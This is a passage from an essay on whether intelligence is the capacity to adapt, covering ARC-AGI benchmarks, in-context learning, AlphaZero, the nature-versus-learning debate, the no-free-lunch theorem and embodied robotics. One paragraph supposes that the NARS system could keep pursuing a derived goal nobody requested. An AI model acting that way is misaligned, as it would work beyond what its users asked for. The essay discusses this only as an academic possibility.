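His definition gives another reason for caution. A score measures skill, but the definition also divides by priors and experience, and outsiders know little about either. The developers trained these models on an enormous amount of text, and nobody outside the companies knows how many ARC-like puzzles or games they included. The hidden test puzzles are new, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers, but they could have practised on thousands of similar puzzles. ARC Prize's review of the 2025 contest reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in a grid, although nobody had told it the colour scheme or that the puzzle was from ARC. Fletcher and Vu Khan make the general point that strong benchmark results may reflect either real progress or heavy optimisation for known types of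 task.

The results still matter. Practice on similar puzzles would not have given a model the rule of a new one, and many researchers had doubted that language models could find such rules at all. The scores are strong evidence that current systems can solve new problems of a familiar kind. They are much weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because a person does well on the puzzles after a few minutes' introduction, while the models may have needed more practice than anyone could get in a lifetime. ARC Prize publishes the cost per puzzle, which was 52 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-1, but that figure leaves out training.

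### Whether learning in context counts as adaptation

A language model that plays an ARC-AGI-3 game normally has fixed parameters. It improves during the game only because the harness puts its earlier moves and their results into its input. (Some entrants in the earlier contests did it differently and retrained their models briefly on the examples in each puzzle.)

Wang's 2022 analysis suggests that the fixed model does not adapt. He describes an ordinary computation as a process that returns to the same starting state after each run, so the same input leads to the same result and the system's ability never changes. The language model fits this description, apart from any random choice among outputs, if we count each reply as a separate run and the whole record of the game as its input.

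However, his own account of an adaptive system suggests otherwise. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a computer system can be adaptive even if its initial state and lifelong experience fully determine its behaviour, so long as its solution to a problem depends on when in that experience the problem comes up. A language model with a growing record of a game behaves this way, since it may walk into a wall early in the game and go round it later from the same position. NARS has mostly fixed inference rules and a changing memory. If NARS adapts, then fixed parameters can't disqualify a language model, because they may play the role of the rules while the record plays the role of the memory.

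A more serious doubt is whether models learn from examples or only use them to recognise a task they already know. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave language models examples of classification tasks with randomly chosen labels. The models did almost as well as with the correct labels, so they had apparently used the examples to recognise the type of task and had learned little from the labels. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels, so that a positive film review counted as negative. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, but large ones tended to follow it, even though it contradicted what they had learned in training about the words. Larger models can evidently learn a new rule from their input. ARC-AGI-3 also suggests this, because a model can't know from training what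 each button does in a game it has never seen.

The capacity is still limited. The record has a maximum length, and because the gains vanish with it, the model's skill rises and drops back over many sessions. A human case may help to judge this. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. Scoville and Milner reported in 1957 that he had scored 112 on an intelligence test, which is above average. He could follow a conversation and solve a problem as long as he kept it in mind. Nobody concluded that he had stopped being intelligent, though he had clearly lost a large part of his ability to adapt. (He could also still learn some manual skills, which a model with fixed parameters can't do in the same way.)

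A language model therefore seems to adapt only when it has its record, and then over minutes or hours. If the harness lets the model save notes and read them in later sessions, the model and harness together can adapt for longer. Wang's requirement of openness is harder to meet, since he wants a system that can keep taking in experience of any kind throughout its life, and present models still depend on their developers for large changes.

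### Where the goals come from

In NARS, goals adapt as well as beliefs. A user gives the system a task, and the system derives further goals from what it believes will help. According to Wang, desires and goals come mostly from experience and stay open to revision. NARS therefore goes further than the Fogels' machines, which could not change their externally set payoff. A derived goal might even outlast its purpose. If NARS decided to collect keys because it wanted to open a door, and then learned that the door was unlocked, it might not have time to trace every consequence and drop the goal of collecting keys. It would then be pursuing something nobody had asked for. I infer this from the design as I have described it, and Wang's papers on the definition report no experiment in which such a lasting drive appeared.

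In the ARC puzzles, people state the goal by asking for the right output. ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to agency because the player has to discover what counts as winning. A system that does so has found a goal that its instructions did not contain. But the game's designers put that goal there, and the model pursues it because its developers trained it to complete tasks and the harness set it to play. Nobody has reported that a model finished a game and then took up an aim of its own, though the tests could hardly show this because they score only progress towards the designers' goal.

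## AlphaZero and the dispute over built-in structure

NARS has fixed inference rules, and the models that play the ARC games have fixed networks, so engineers designed part of each system before it began adapting. Some researchers think this designed part matters most, and that no amount of adaptation will produce general intelligence without the right architecture. Much of the dispute over this view has been about AlphaZero, a program DeepMind announced in December 2017. It taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) well enough to beat leading programs in all three, and DeepMind described it as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate.

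### How AlphaZero learns

According to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the program combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position as input. It outputs a probability for each move and a single value, which estimates how the game will end. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the search explores 800 possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, and that it has seldom tried.
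2. The program picks a move in proportion to how often the search tried it.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, with a score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. A learning rule adjusts the network, and the program plays new games with the adjusted version.

The learning rule reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the final score and v is the value the network predicted. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match π, the share of the search that went to each move. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small.

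Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, but the search tries the first 200 times and the second 600 times. The network then learns to give them probabilities closer to 25 and 75 per cent. It comes to favour the second move without needing those 800 attempts, and the next search starts from better probabilities.

AlphaZero's networks, like Blondie24's, began with random parameters. Blondie24 played about 126,000 games in six months on a desktop computer, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours on about 5,000 specialised processors. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish 28–0 with 72 draws, the shogi program Elmo 90–8 with two draws, and an earlier DeepMind program at Go 60–40. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so evaluating positions well had replaced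 a great deal of search.

### What AlphaZero learned and what DeepMind supplied

| DeepMind supplied | AlphaZero learned |
|---|---|
| The rules, including when a game ends and who has won | Which moves deserve attention |
| The tree search | Who is likely to win from a given position |
| A network whose inputs and layers match the grid of the board | The twelve most common human chess openings, which it found by itself |
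| A maximum game length, and random noise scaled to the usual number of legal moves | |
| The scores for winning, drawing and losing | |

Some of the built-in structure mattered less than we might expect. The network was convolutional, meaning that it detected the same small patterns everywhere on the board. This suits Go better than chess, because a group of stones means much the same in most places, while a pawn's moves depend on its row. AlphaZero still learned chess with it. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped encoding of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower, but the final result was almost the same.

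The learning method worked for three games, but each trained network could play only one. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The network's parameters adapted, but DeepMind supplied the goal by scoring the results. Self-play gave the program a steadily stronger opponent, but the objective for both sides was always to win, and no other goal appeared.

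### Marcus's case for innate machinery

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought DeepMind had drawn the wrong conclusion from AlphaZero's success. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) treats cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three. AlphaZero had the rules, the search and the convolutional layers built in.

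Marcus contrasted AlphaZero with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games from screen pixels, without a tree search or any rules. He thought the earlier system probably could not master Go, in which case AlphaZero's advantage must come partly from what its programmers had added. He suspected that DeepMind had tried the earlier system on Go and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence.

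AlphaZero's inflexibility is better evidence. It might need retraining from scratch to play on a board of a different size or to try to lose, while a person could do either after a one-sentence explanation. So its built-in structure was also more specific to these games than anything a human baby is likely to have. Marcus proposed building in ten things that were more general, including representations of objects, causality, places and paths, and a capacity for cost-benefit analysis. He reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said at a 2017 debate that none of the ten had to be innate.

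Marcus also predicted that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more innate machinery than a system for only one of them. DeepMind's MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2019, did not support this prediction. It learned its own model of how each game worked, matched AlphaZero at the board games without having the rules for its search, and set records on Atari. But people had designed MuZero's tree search, and nobody at DeepMind had shown that a system could learn that too.

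Marcus admits that his positive argument is weaker than his criticism. Built-in knowledge clearly helped in board games, but nobody had systematically tested which kinds help across many different problems.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but progress then stalls until a more general method overtakes them by using more computation. His examples include the deep search that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, statistical speech recognition, and computer vision.

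The argument depends on computation getting cheaper. Suppose that some hand-coded knowledge improves a program as much as a tenfold increase in computing would, and that the cost of computing halves every two years. A rival that uses only computation will catch up in less than seven years. This assumes that the rival's method keeps improving with more computation, and that the hand-coded program cannot make equally good use of it. Sutton accepts that a program could in principle combine hand-coded knowledge with heavy computation, but says that in practice time spent on one leaves less for the other.

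The example of AlphaZero cannot settle the dispute between Marcus and Sutton, because Marcus counts tree search as innate machinery and Sutton counts search as one of the two most important general methods. Both also credit convolution. They disagree about whether to build in content. Marcus would build in ways of representing objects, space and causes, whereas Sutton thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex and would build in only the methods that can discover them.

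Image recognition has since provided a fairer test. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google replaced convolution with a transformer, the architecture used in most language models. Transformers assume much less about images than convolutional networks do. The transformer did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on 300 million. This supports Marcus's case for built-in structure when data are scarce, but supports Sutton's case against it when there is plenty of data.

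The transformer, however, is a human design. In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) estimates that a typical machine-learning project involves at least fifty human choices, from the number of layers to the speed of learning. He argues that larger models have not reduced this dependence on human choices. These choices show why a general method can still have built-in structure.

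### The no-free-lunch theorem

Marcus supports the claim that a learner must start with something by citing a mathematical result. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a version for search methods. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a problem, which assigns a value to every possible solution. The method examines m different solutions, and d is the list of values it finds, in order. P is the probability of getting that list. The sum of this probability over every possible problem is the same for both methods. So all search methods do equally well on average, and a method that beats random guessing on some problems must do worse than random on others.

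Suppose three boxes stand in a row, each with or without a coin, and a person may open two. Anna and Ben both open the left box first. Anna thinks coins lie together, so if she finds one she opens the middle box next, and otherwise she opens the right one. Ben does the opposite. A 1 stands for a box with a coin:

| Boxes | Coins Anna finds | Coins Ben finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
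| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Anna does better if coins tend to lie together. In the six rows where coins and gaps do not alternate, she finds seven coins and Ben finds five. In the other two rows, she finds one and he finds three. We can't say which method is better until we know something about how the coins got there.

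Wolpert and Macready add that knowing some pattern exists is not enough to choose a method. If Anna knows only that the coins are not there at random, she still can't tell whether to use her method or Ben's. A method does well when it fits the problems it is used on. Natural selection, too, presumably works as well as it does because a small genetic change often has a small effect, so variants close to a successful one are worth trying.

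So no searcher can be best on all problems, but "all problems" here includes every possible arrangement of values, and nearly all of these have no usable pattern. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) explains that giving them equal weight is a tool for proving results, not a claim about the real world. The theorem is therefore a poor argument for specialised programs, though *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use it to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists.

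Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested how specialised a learner has to be. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, into images and trained convolutional networks on them. The tables had no spatial layout, yet the networks learned to predict new cases. They also found that untrained language models with random parameters already favoured simple sequences over complicated ones. They conclude that real data from very different fields tend to be simple, so a single flexible learner that prefers simple explanations can work in many of them.

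Wolpert replies to such arguments that a preference for simplicity is still an assumption about the world. That is correct, but it is a much weaker assumption than Marcus's list. The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumption, but it doesn't establish whether "the world is mostly simple" is enough or whether the learner must also start with concepts of objects, places and causes.

### Zador's argument from the genome

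In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and colts walk within hours of birth. They have had too little experience to learn these skills, so he concluded that their brains must already have most of the necessary wiring.

The genome cannot list that wiring connection by connection, at least in humans. Zador's calculation starts with a genome of about 3 billion letters, each carrying two bits of information, for a total of 6 billion bits. A brain with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections would need about 37 bits to name the target of each connection, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain, and Zador suggested that this "genomic bottleneck" favours wiring rules useful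 in many situations.

Marcus cites evidence that these rules can do a lot without experience. Over 90 per cent of our genes are active in brain development, and the basic structure of a newborn's brain forms even when its nerve cells cannot signal one another.

Someone who holds that intelligence is the capacity to adapt can reply, as with the divisions of the brain, that evolution produced this wiring by adaptation. Zador would agree. He describes evolution as an outer loop and learning as an inner one, and compares the training of artificial networks partly to evolution. Marcus calls the reply one of the weakest he has heard. He says that if we stretch "learning" to cover evolution, we might as well say that rock formations are the product of learning.

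That comparison seems unfair if adaptation is defined carefully, because populations of animals, unlike rocks, make copies that inherit what worked. Marcus has a stronger argument when he says that evolution builds prior knowledge into an animal, and so is not an alternative to having it. The colt's ability to walk came from adaptation by its species rather than by the colt itself, so Wang, whose definition covers only changes within one lifetime, would not count it as the colt's intelligence.

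Engineers still need to know whether artificial evolution can find such structure in the time they have.

### AutoML-Zero

Esteban Real, Chen Liang, David So and Quoc Le tried to find out at Google in 2020. Their system, AutoML-Zero, evolved learning algorithms instead of solutions to one problem. Each candidate was a short program with one part to set up its memory, one to make a prediction, and one to learn from the right answer. The programs began empty, and evolution filled them with instructions from a list of about 65 simple mathematical operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices. The system repeatedly took a few programs from the population, copied the best with a random change, and removed the oldest.

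On one group of tasks, evolution found a two-layer neural network together with gradient descent, the standard way of training it. Nobody had included either as a ready-made instruction. On tasks that involved telling apart two kinds of object in small pictures, evolution added techniques that human researchers also use, such as averaging the parameters over time. The best program was right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 82 per cent for a simple network people had designed. When training examples were scarce, programs evolved to add random noise, much as engineers do to stop a network from memorising its data.

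This is good evidence that adaptation can discover structure that engineers usually supply. But Real and his colleagues had separated prediction from learning in advance, supplied the right answer after each prediction, chosen the operations and the memory size, and defined the score. They also used small neural networks to generate the answers for the first group of tasks, so a small neural network was an especially good solution. The resulting programs were much simpler than a transformer or AlphaZero's search.

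### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

By 2026 some researchers were combining the two positions. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) propose adaptability as the goal of AI research. A system would have superhuman adaptable intelligence if it could adapt to exceed people at anything they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. They would measure this by how quickly the system learns new tasks. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they object to calling such a system "general" and to using people as the standard.

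They argue that human intelligence is itself specialised. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, yet an ordinary computer program beats him easily. They think that evolution fitted us for a narrow range of tasks and that we overlook the rest because we can't see our own blind spots.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected when LeCun made this argument in 2025, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, a brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

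Hassabis seems to have the stronger argument. A tiny fraction of all possible problems may still include nearly every problem worth solving, since most possible problems have no usable pattern, and Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks from their definition. In the chess example, playing strength is also the wrong measure for people who care about adaptation. Carlsen plays worse than a computer, but he learned chess even though nothing in human evolution prepared him for it. Goldfeder and colleagues are right, though, that an ability which needs unlimited time has little practical use.

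Their argument for specialised systems has a similar problem. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and conclude that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either. But averaged over all possible problems, the specialist does no better than the generalist, so their conclusion has to rest on a separate argument they make about resources. If a system with limited computing power learns two unrelated tasks, it has less computing power for each, and learning one may interfere with the other. This is plausible, and AlphaFold's success with proteins shows what concentrating on one task can achieve. But they accept that tasks with a shared structure can help each other, so whether specialists do better depends on which tasks we combine. They also accept Sutton's bitter lesson, which is compatible with specialisation because a program can concentrate on proteins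 without its engineers knowing much about them.

### World models and language models

Goldfeder and colleagues also favour a particular architecture, though they say their goal does not require it. Their preferred systems have a world model, which predicts how the surroundings will change, including in response to actions. A robot with a good world model could test a plan internally before moving. The model would predict a compact summary of the situation rather than every pixel, because most details of a scene are unpredictable and irrelevant. LeCun's position has therefore moved some way towards Marcus's since their debate, although LeCun would build in the machinery for learning about the world and have the system learn the facts from experience.

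They doubt that language models can replace such a system. LeCun argues that a model that writes text one piece at a time has some chance e of going wrong at each step, so its chance of still being right after n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 per cent, that chance is about 37 per cent after 100 steps and less than one in 20,000 after 1,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. A language model can recover by running its program, reading the error message and fixing the fault. AlphaEvolve could discard failed edits and build on successful ones over 15 mutations, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 required long sequences of actions in unfamiliar games. These results are hard to reconcile with the prediction that errors must ruin any long task.

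A language model may also form a world model without anyone building one in. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Othello is far simpler than the real world, so this shows only that a language model can form a world model on its own.

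LeCun's other doubts are harder to test with results like these. A system that predicts summaries of video might learn about physical objects from much less experience than a language model needs, and success with text, programs and games doesn't rule that out. But Goldfeder and colleagues report no experiment that compares the two kinds of system with equal data and computing power, so their preferred architecture remains a proposal.

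### Whether architecture and adaptation are rivals

Architecture and adaptation mostly explain different things. A system's architecture is what it has before it starts to learn, while adaptation is how it improves and, for an animal, how it got its architecture. Marcus and Sutton agree that a learner needs both. The two conflict mainly when an engineer must decide which to work on, and the better choice then depends on whether data and computation are plentiful, as they were for AlphaZero, or scarce, as they are for a newborn colt.

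This does not refute the claim that intelligence is the capacity to adapt, but it does mean that adaptation explains intelligence less completely than the claim suggests. Two systems can follow the same learning rule and differ greatly in how well they adapt, because one starts with assumptions that fit its surroundings. A defender of the claim still has to explain where the capacity to adapt comes from, and part of the explanation will be built-in structure.

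The dispute has less bearing on whether agency would emerge. A tree search or a world model helps a system pursue a goal, but someone still has to define success. DeepMind scored AlphaZero on wins, and Real and his colleagues scored AutoML-Zero on predictions. Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that adapt to any task with "utility", but they leave others to define that term.

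## Rodney Brooks's robots and the case for a body

AlphaZero receives each chess position as an exact table of numbers, and its moves always succeed because it never has to pick up a piece. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that problems like chess leave out the hardest part of intelligence, which is coping with a physical world that nobody has simplified in advance. He thought researchers should begin with simple robots that could do this. One of his best-known robots was a six-legged walker called Genghis.

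### How Genghis walked

Most robots of the time used their sensors to build an internal map, used the map to plan a series of actions, and then carried them out. Brooks connected sensors to motors much more directly, through many small units arranged in layers. Each layer adds one behaviour, and the robot still works if someone switches off the later layers. A later layer influences an earlier one by blocking its messages or substituting its own. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture.

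Genghis was about 35 centimetres long and weighed about a kilogram. Each leg had one motor to swing it forwards and backwards and another to lift it. Brooks (1989) explains in *A Robot that Walks* that 57 small finite-state machines controlled the robot. They resembled the Fogels' machines but also had timers and could store a few numbers.

| Layer | What it senses | What it does | Machines so far |
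|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standing | Nothing outside the robot | Holds each leg in a standing position | 12 |
| 2. Simple walking | The positions last sent to the leg motors | Lifts and swings the legs in rhythm | 32 |
| 3. Force balancing | The load on each lifting motor | Eases off a leg that presses too hard, for instance on a rock | 44 |
| 4. Leg lifting | Resistance as a leg swings forward | Lifts that leg higher on the next step | 50 |
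| 5. Whiskers | Contact with an obstacle in front | Lifts the front leg on that side higher | 52 |
| 6. Pitch stabilisation | Steep forward or backward tilt | Stops heavily loaded legs from giving way | 54 |
| 7. Prowling | Infrared signs of movement nearby | Lets the robot walk only when something moves | 56 |
| 8. Steered prowling | The direction of that movement | Shortens the backward swing of the legs on that side, which turns the robot towards it | 57 |

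Walking comes from the second layer, which gives each leg three reflexes. A leg lifts when it receives a trigger signal, and a raised leg swings forward and pushes back down. Another machine, shared by all six legs, adds up their swing angles, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and nudges the legs until the total is zero.

Suppose one leg lifts and swings forward 25 degrees. The total is now 25, so the shared machine sends every leg a message to move back. The raised leg's own reflex blocks the message, and the other five legs each move back 5 degrees. Their feet are on the ground, so this pushes the body forward.

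The last machine in the layer is a timer that sends the trigger signals. If it lifts three legs together every 1.2 seconds, the robot walks with the alternating tripod gait common in insects. If it lifts one leg every 0.4 seconds, a ripple runs from the back legs to the front. No part of the robot contains a plan of a whole step, but the timer and the balancing machine coordinate all six legs, so the walking is not fully decentralised. Brooks claims only that it needs "very limited central coordination".

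The later layers helped on rough ground. Brooks had the robot walk over a 5-centimetre obstacle and recorded how much its tilt varied over 12 seconds. Force balancing cut the variation in forward and backward tilt by 35 per cent, and adding pitch stabilisation brought the reduction to 47 per cent. He reports results for only this obstacle, so the exact figures mean little.

People developed the network, which the paper's subtitle calls "carefully evolved", by adding one layer at a time and testing the result. This version of Genghis did not learn. It could follow a person who walked slowly because its designers had added the prowling and steering machines for that purpose, although its leg circuits received no information about people. Like Zador, Brooks thought that most animals have much of their skill built in.

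In 1990 Pattie Maes and Brooks gave Genghis a way to learn. Switches on its belly gave negative feedback when the body touched the floor, and a trailing wheel gave positive feedback when the robot moved forward. Within minutes it learned to walk with a tripod gait. The robot adapted the conditions that activated each leg movement, but Maes and Brooks supplied the goal by choosing what would trigger positive and negative feedback.

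### Brooks and Dreyfus against disembodied reason

Brooks turned this way of working into a general argument in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation". He pointed out that evolution took about 3 billion years to get from single cells to insects, but only about 450 million more to get to humans, and that writing is about 5,000 years old. He inferred that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and sense its surroundings well enough to survive. This inference is shaky, because evolution was not directed at producing reasoning, and the time it took may be a poor measure of how hard reasoning is to engineer.

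Brooks's complaint about simplified problems is more convincing. A program might contain the facts that a person can sit on a chair and can stand on a chair, and deduce that a hungry person could stand on one to reach some bananas. But its programmers did the hard part when they picked the chair out of a cluttered room and decided that only those two facts about it mattered.

Brooks preferred to have a robot sense the world directly. Genghis needs no map of a rock if a leg that hits it lifts higher on the next step. A later retrospective, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his view that researchers understood human intelligence too poorly to divide it into the right parts. He therefore wanted them to build complete simple creatures and extend them. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) called such robots "situated" because they respond to their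 immediate surroundings, and "embodied" because they do so through bodies.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been making a related argument since the 1960s, most fully in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs at the time stored knowledge as separate facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that a program must determine whether a fact is relevant to the situation before using it. If further rules settle that, the program must determine when those rules apply, and so on without end. In his view, people avoid this regress because they have bodies with needs and skills. A tired person already sees a chair as something to sit on, without starting from neutral facts about it.

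Dreyfus liked Brooks's rejection of internal models but didn't think the robots solved this problem. In a 2007 paper on AI and the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he objected that the robots respond only to fixed features of their surroundings. A touch on one of Genghis's whiskers, for example, has the same effect whatever else is happening. He thought a machine would need a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains, for the same things to matter to it as matter to us.

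Language models have since weakened Dreyfus's case. They usually pick out the relevant facts in an everyday situation, although nobody wrote rules of relevance for them. They learned what is relevant from examples, so their success doesn't show that the rule-based programs he attacked could have worked. But he also doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do without sharing our bodies and needs, and they have done so far better than he expected.

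These arguments combine three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that a body helps a system learn, that general intelligence requires a body, and that only a living body can have goals of its own.

### Bodies that make learning easier

In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), Agrim Gupta, Silvio Savarese, Surya Ganguli and Li Fei-Fei tested how bodies affect learning. They evolved simulated animals, each with a head and jointed limbs. A mutation could add or remove a limb, or change a limb's length, angle or motor strength.

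The experiment began with 576 random bodies. Each had a neural network that learned to control it by reinforcement learning over 5 million simulation steps. A body's fitness was how well it performed at the end. The best body in a random group of four became a parent, and its mutated offspring replaced the oldest body in the population. The offspring inherited only the body, so its network had to learn from scratch. Each run tested about 4,000 bodies, for a total of about 20 billion steps.

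Some populations evolved on flat ground and others among hills, steps and rubble. A third group evolved on the same rough terrain but also had to push a box to a target. Gupta and his colleagues then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new networks to control them on eight other tasks, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing environment beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight. The gap widened when the researchers cut the training time to a fifth, so the bodies from harder environments also made learning faster.

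Within about ten generations, the average time to learn the original task had roughly halved, although selection rewarded only the final performance. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that animals can evolve to learn easily, or even be born with, abilities their ancestors had to learn with effort. The researchers attribute the faster learning to later bodies being more stable and wasting less energy, which left the network with less to control.

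This makes the shape of a body a kind of built-in structure, like AlphaZero's tree search. The evidence is good for movement tasks, though a few of the test tasks resembled the harder environments, which probably explains part of the advantage. The experiment doesn't show that a body would help a system learn algebra. It also didn't produce any new drive, since the researchers set the rewards for moving forward and delivering the box.

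### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Language models are the obvious test for the claim that general intelligence requires a body. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that these models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, the four considered three rising levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as a gold-medal performance at an olympiad, and revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the first two. In a March 2025 test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

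A comment on the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a reply to the objection that intelligence requires a body. The reply is that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his intelligence was undiminished. The reply's conclusion is that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence".

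Two of the commenters thought this argument was too hasty. Daniel Story pointed out that the *Nature* article defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then treats it as biased to include tasks that involve movement. Working out how to carry a hot pan through a crowded kitchen is surely a cognitive task, even if Eddy Chen and his co-authors could reply that moving a muscle isn't. Will Conner, who had quoted the passage, thought they had missed the point of the objection. As he understands it, a body matters because it gives a system feedback from its surroundings to adapt to, and Hawking received plenty of such feedback.

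Hawking is also a poor example because he grew up able-bodied and fell ill as a young man. His case shows that someone can use intelligence without much movement, but it doesn't show that someone can acquire it that way. Children with spinal muscular atrophy are better evidence. Many never walk, yet they usually develop normal intelligence. Still, they can see, hear and feel, and they can get other people to do things for them.

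Other critics rejected the reliance on performance. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the same discussion, imagined a table that listed a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test, but only the people who compiled it would be intelligent. He concluded that we may reasonably consider how a machine produces its answers. His example refutes a definition of intelligence by output alone, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires a body. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro objected that models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and check their work. GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the complaint about long tasks but don't address the one about goals.

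Another reply is that the models borrowed their knowledge from people with bodies. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes that a language model's contact with the physical world comes through human descriptions. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader described how Gary Smith, a statistician, asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the animal well, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. The reader blamed a lack of experience outside text. Another reader, who suspected that developers had added vision to their models as an afterthought, expected the fault to disappear within one to three years.

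Perhaps no language model could exist if people with bodies had not first written so much. Bodies would then be a necessary part of a model's history, as they are of every book's, but it would not follow that the model itself needs one. *What General Intelligence Requires* concludes that our concepts depend on sensing and moving, but that the strong claim about disembodied systems "goes beyond the available evidence".

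Some defenders of embodiment therefore set a weaker requirement than having a body. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) suggests that embodiment is better understood as situated action, meaning action within particular surroundings. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni had already responded to Brooks by proposing that researchers could study complete agents in software environments such as operating systems, more cheaply than with robots. By that standard, a program that edits code and reads the resulting error messages is situated. The weaker requirement seems reasonable, because a system can't adapt to the consequences of its actions if it never encounters them, but a machine without a body can meet it.

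Recent robotics has also reversed the order Brooks expected, in which movement comes first and language is a fairly easy addition. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that controls a wheeled robot with arms. The robot could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though not reliably. The developers started from a network trained on images and text from the web, and less than 3 per cent of the examples in the first phase of π0.5's training came from mobile robots doing household jobs. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026), a review of ways to join language models to robots, likewise treats the language model as a foundation.

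Brooks is not persuaded. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands well from videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, and videos don't record what they detect. He may well be right about dexterity, but this claim is narrower than the one he made in 1991. It implies that a system needs a body to learn physical skills, whereas he had expected that reasoning would also have to be built on those skills.

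### Organisms that make themselves

Eddy Chen and his co-authors accept that language models don't form independent goals. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked a question, and say that intelligence does not require autonomy. Their position is compatible with the view that only a living body can have goals of its own.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger defends that view in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023). He sees three differences between organisms and algorithms:

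- An organism makes and repairs itself, so it has goals that come from its own need to keep going. An algorithm gets both its target and the computer it runs on from somebody else.
- In an organism, nothing separates the instructions from the material that carries them out. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on different hardware.
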